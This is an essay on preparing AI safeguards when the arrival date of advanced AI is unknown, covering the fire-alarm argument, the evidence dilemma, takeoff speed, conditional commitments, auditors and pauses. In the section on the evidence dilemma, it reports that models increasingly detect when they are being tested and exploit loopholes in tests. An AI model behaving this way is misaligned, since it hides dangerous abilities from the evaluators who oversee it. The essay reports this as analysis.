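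Three years is a short time for this kind of work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord allows about five years from the first plan for a book until it has an effect. He lists new research fields, doctorates and careers in government among the other efforts that are slow to produce results. Treaties can take even longer. Anthropic points out that countries needed decades to build the inspections and trust behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

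### Why no alarm rings

People who need three years to finish a job by an unknown deadline would like a signal to begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they will never get one. He started from an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person looks to the others for signs of worry, sees that they appear calm and does nothing.

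A ringing alarm is a less reliable sign of fire than visible smoke, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish. Yudkowsky claims that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like the alarm. Sceptics can always explain an achievement away, and sometimes they are right. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

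Even the people closest to an invention may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own reactor sustained one in Chicago. By late 1942 his team could predict to within a few layers of graphite when the reactor would sustain a chain reaction, but hardly anyone outside the project knew that it existed. Yudkowsky concludes that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so how hard the problem looks to an ordinary expert is a poor guide.

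Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. It is hard to see how they could be sure about the next few decades when they were so unsure about the next two years. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's advice on acting under this uncertainty: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

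Events in 2026 support only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He expected that people would never be able to call AGI imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking foolish. By the autumn, little of that fear remained. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to understand or control them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Yudkowsky did allow that people might talk this way very near the end, so a reader who thinks the end is near can still treat 2026 as evidence for his view.

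The evidence remained as open to dispute as he had predicted. Because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project came to believe that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, while Ege Erdil still thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was unlikely. People now say openly that they see warning signs, but they still disagree about whether to act on them.

### The evidence dilemma

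The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty governments face. If they act on limited evidence, their measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI ability could catch society unprepared or make prevention impossible. A year later, Bengio and colleagues added that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work.

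The people who write these reports have had this problem themselves. In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl issued an early update, explaining in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that publishing once a year was no longer enough to keep up. The second edition appeared in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. When METR released its assessment in November 2026, the newest of that evidence was about eleven months old. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's models had made as much progress in those months as they would have made in nearly two years at the old rate.

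The dilemma is harder because waiting may make the evidence about AI worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. METR has also had trouble finding tasks long enough to test the latest models. A government that delayed action in 2024 to get clearer test results would have found the 2026 results harder to interpret.

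### What a missed date costs

A forecaster can lose credibility without making a mistake. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the one that produces the 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls. More than a third of the time, no 1 appears in the first 20 rolls. Someone who keeps saying "about 20 more" is right each time but sounds like they are making excuses for a failed prediction.

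Ord makes the same point about AI. Academics who name a year may hope that people will take it as a median, he writes, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people had heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and newspapers had reported it as a sharp prediction. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was much less certain. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave such AI only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 25 years.

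Ord therefore wants forecasters to give the whole range, but he recognises that an official may treat a wide range as permission to choose the most convenient date in it. He compares such an official to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and who plans as if it won't erupt because experts consider that credible too.

Lost credibility matters most for slow work, which needs steady funding through years in which nothing happens. In 2025 the best-known forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. A ministry that shelved its plans after the first revision would have lost several months of a three-year project before the second.

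### Whether a slow ramp is safer

A gradual takeoff ought to make all of this easier, since people could watch AI improve and respond as they go. Altman, who leads OpenAI, has argued for reaching AGI soon but with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post, tries to make the strongest case for this view, although its two authors don't fully accept it. It argues that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can test safety methods on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, governments can regulate what they see, and the public can learn to live with AI. People can also use each model to help make the next one safe, if the next is only slightly more capable.

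The argument implies that building AI sooner might make the transition safer. If companies stop training large models while chips keep getting better and cheaper, unused computing power builds up, and the first model trained after the pause could be a sudden leap. One commenter on the post estimated very roughly that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later, when AI is more capable. On those figures, a pause is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it.

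But the same reasoning favours slowing down once takeoff has begun. If the doubling that METR found at Anthropic is the start of a takeoff, the current months are the valuable ones, and a pause would add to them. Unused computing power would still build up during the pause, so people would have to plan its end as carefully as its beginning. A more basic objection, from another comment on the post, is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

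The events of 2026 give some support to the hope that people learn from smaller failures. In September, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a series of incidents and stark new warnings from AI researchers had moved self-improving AI from an abstract risk to the centre of public debate. If takeoff had happened overnight, there would have been no such incidents to learn from. But Martin also thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, so people may recognise the danger and still not act on it.

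Gradual change can also make people slower to respond. In the smoke experiment, the smoke thickened steadily for several minutes, and most groups of students sat through it. A safety team can build the same mistake into its rules. Suppose it orders a review whenever a new model is at least 50 per cent more capable than the one before, and each new model is 40 per cent more capable. After six models, ability has risen more than sevenfold and the team has never ordered a review. Comparing every model with the same starting point would solve this, but it would not help people who have got used to being impressed every few months.

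Gradual progress gives less warning than it appears to if it accelerates. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 16 times its present ability, people act when it reaches 4 times, and their response takes a year to put in place. If ability doubles every six months, they act after one year and the danger comes after two, so the response is just in time. If the last two doublings take three months each, the response is half a year late, even though AI passed through every level in between without a sudden jump.

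Gradual progress is still safer than a sudden jump, because there are warnings first. How much safer depends on whether people have decided beforehand which warnings they will act on, and on how long acting takes.

### The case for waiting

Uncertainty can also be a good reason to hold back. People who don't know which safeguard will work may do better to spend a year finding out than three years building the wrong one. Google DeepMind concedes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that research on future problems may study measures that later turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Precautions that rest on thin evidence are also more likely to backfire.

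The three-year safeguard shows when this objection holds. Suppose only one of two possible designs works, and research will show which one after a year. Waiting for the answer then does no harm, because a start in one year is no more likely to be too late than a start now. If the answer takes two years, waiting for it does raise the risk of starting too late.

| Plan | Chance that a working safeguard is ready in time |
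|---|---|
| Wait two years for the answer, then build | 25% |
| Pick a design at random now, and switch after two years if it is wrong | 50% |
| Build both designs now | 75% |

In this case, choosing a design blindly is better than waiting, and paying for both designs is better still. Waiting is wise if the information will arrive soon enough to use.

News about the date rarely arrives early enough for long preparations. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are about to happen, when only the crudest responses will remain possible. In the autumn of 2026, important news about timing did arrive, and forecasters moved their dates by a year or more within three months. But if their new dates are right, the news came roughly a year before the event, too late to begin preparations that take three years.

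Early rules have already gone wrong in a small way. Some governments decide which AI models need special care by the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have since found they can also make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while working on an answer. A threshold based only on training can fail to cover these models. The lesson is modest, though, because a government can amend a threshold more quickly than it can write a law and hire inspectors from nothing.

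Google DeepMind responds to this dilemma by preparing now for some risks and deferring work on others until there is more evidence about the abilities involved. It rules out "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. The company can defer some of the work because it expects few large jumps in ability as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. But it also accepts that the overall pace may accelerate, which would shorten the time between the evidence and the harm. Deferral is therefore reasonable for safeguards that take months to build but much riskier for those that take years.

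Another reply is that the best preparations don't depend on knowing the date. Bengio and colleagues describe measures that help a society absorb and recover from shocks, such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. Software repair is a good example, because fixing a flaw makes people safer whether superhuman AI is one year away or twenty. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, so many that fixing them became the hard part.

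Work of this kind is also less affected by an uncertain deadline because its benefits arrive gradually. If the three-year safeguard delivered a third of its protection each year instead of all of it at the end, starting now would give 83 per cent of full protection on average, rather than 75 per cent. Starting in two years would give 58 per cent instead of 25. Funders who don't know the date should therefore prefer projects that are useful when half done, and look for ways to divide other projects into useful stages.

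Resilience works well against fraud, cyberattacks and accidents, but less well against loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A society can't plan to recover from something it has no way to end, so somebody has to build the safeguard before control is lost.

### Promises that depend on a condition

A company or government can avoid naming a date by promising to act once AI reaches a certain ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which contain "if-then" commitments of this kind. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one such promise. It led the company to make a public admission in November 2026, but little changed at once.

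If a safeguard tied to a condition takes three years to build, the condition still has to be met at least three years before the danger, and nobody can set it at the right level without a view of how fast AI will improve. The approach works better if people do the slow work first and use the condition only to activate the safeguard. A government could draft the law, hire the inspectors and agree on the tests now, then bring the law into force when a company reports a certain speedup.

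A comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out that people obey fire alarms partly because their schools drilled them as children, so even a rather arbitrary signal might work if the people responding had practised. Companies and governments could rehearse what they would do on the day a laboratory announced that AI had doubled its pace. If they had rehearsed by November 2026, Anthropic's announcement might have set off a response within days.

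### Reports and auditors

The Wright brothers and Fermi show how far insiders can be ahead of everyone else. Regular reports on how much AI speeds up research inside each company would narrow that gap. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that AI was already close to doubling the speed of its research, but the public learned this only in November. Under the model that Lifland and colleagues used in August, so large an effect by November was very unlikely. If Anthropic had published its estimate in August, they might have revised their view up to three months earlier. Three extra months would help little with a safeguard that takes three years, but would matter a lot if superhuman AI research is only a year away.

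At the end of November, Amodei proposed rules that would make such information routinely available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for a law requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Eli Lifland (2026) supports these proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The proposals' main advantage is that they cover models the public never sees, where self-improvement may happen first.

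The US government has so far relied on agreement with companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that on 3 December they set deadlines for four goals of an existing accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

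The one real merit of fixed deadlines here is that nobody has to agree on a forecast before meeting them. But the auditors will start before the standards are ready for the controls they are supposed to check. The accord also came too late to make any difference in 2026, since its first deadline is December 31. If auditors with full access had been working in the summer, they could have compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private one. METR made that comparison, but only because Anthropic let it.

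### Slowing down

The measures discussed so far help people cope with an unknown date, while pacing and pausing are meant to delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that prevention could keep up. His November essay proposes a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

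Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each step would delay AI. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges. For the legal waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher; 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
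| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities, probably a slight underestimate |

These delays are short because work continues during the wait. A company can keep using its previous model, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. If a 60-to-90-day rule had applied throughout 2026, Anthropic's researchers in mid-October would have been using the models of mid-July to mid-August. Progress would have been slower, but much of the acceleration would still have happened. Postponing one training run slows progress even less, since researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime.

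A delay of a few months helps only if a safeguard is almost complete. In the three-year example, a five-month delay would not change any of the probabilities in the table. A two-year pause would move the possible dates to years 3, 6 and 14. Work that starts now would then always be ready in time, and work that starts in two years would be late 25 per cent of the time instead of 75. A long pause is the only measure here that removes the earliest dates, provided that people use it to build the safeguards.

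People who take the danger seriously disagree most sharply about whether anyone should or could impose such a pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, once the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

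The practical obstacle to a joint pause is verification. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. One company can stop on its own, but that would mainly change who leads. A workable agreement also has to state what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. If the pause ends badly, years of unused progress could be applied to AI research all at once, causing the abrupt start that Christiano had warned about in earlier writing.

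Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. His suspicion is fair, since a general slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei's November proposals partly address it, because they would let the government stop a company from releasing a model or using it internally.

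### Working for early and late dates at once

Ord recommends dividing effort among the possible dates instead of planning only for the most likely one. Society will be least prepared if AI comes early, so he would give the early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he put his median for transformative AI at 2038 but could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He would keep funding slow projects, and he wanted governments to build institutions and treaties that may take many years while also guarding against early AI. Ord thinks that governments do too little about the early dates, while people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting the late ones.

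Ord's argument for slow projects depends on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive. In March, he put the chance of its arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book or an institute that needs five years keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. If it would do twice as much good as the best quick project, it is still the better choice, at 1.6 to 1. Someone who was persuaded by the November forecasts and put the chance at 60 per cent would value the same project at 0.8 and choose the quick one. People who share Ord's method but now expect transformative AI sooner should therefore take on fewer slow projects than he suggested, but still some.

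Funding both quick and long projects would have served a funder well in 2026. Moving all the money to long projects after the forecasts slipped in 2025 would have left little ready by November. Funding only quick projects would have produced tests and security improvements, but no work on verification, which any international pause depends on. In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. If governments want to be able to pause AI development in 2029, people need to be working on inspections now, including people who doubt they will be needed.
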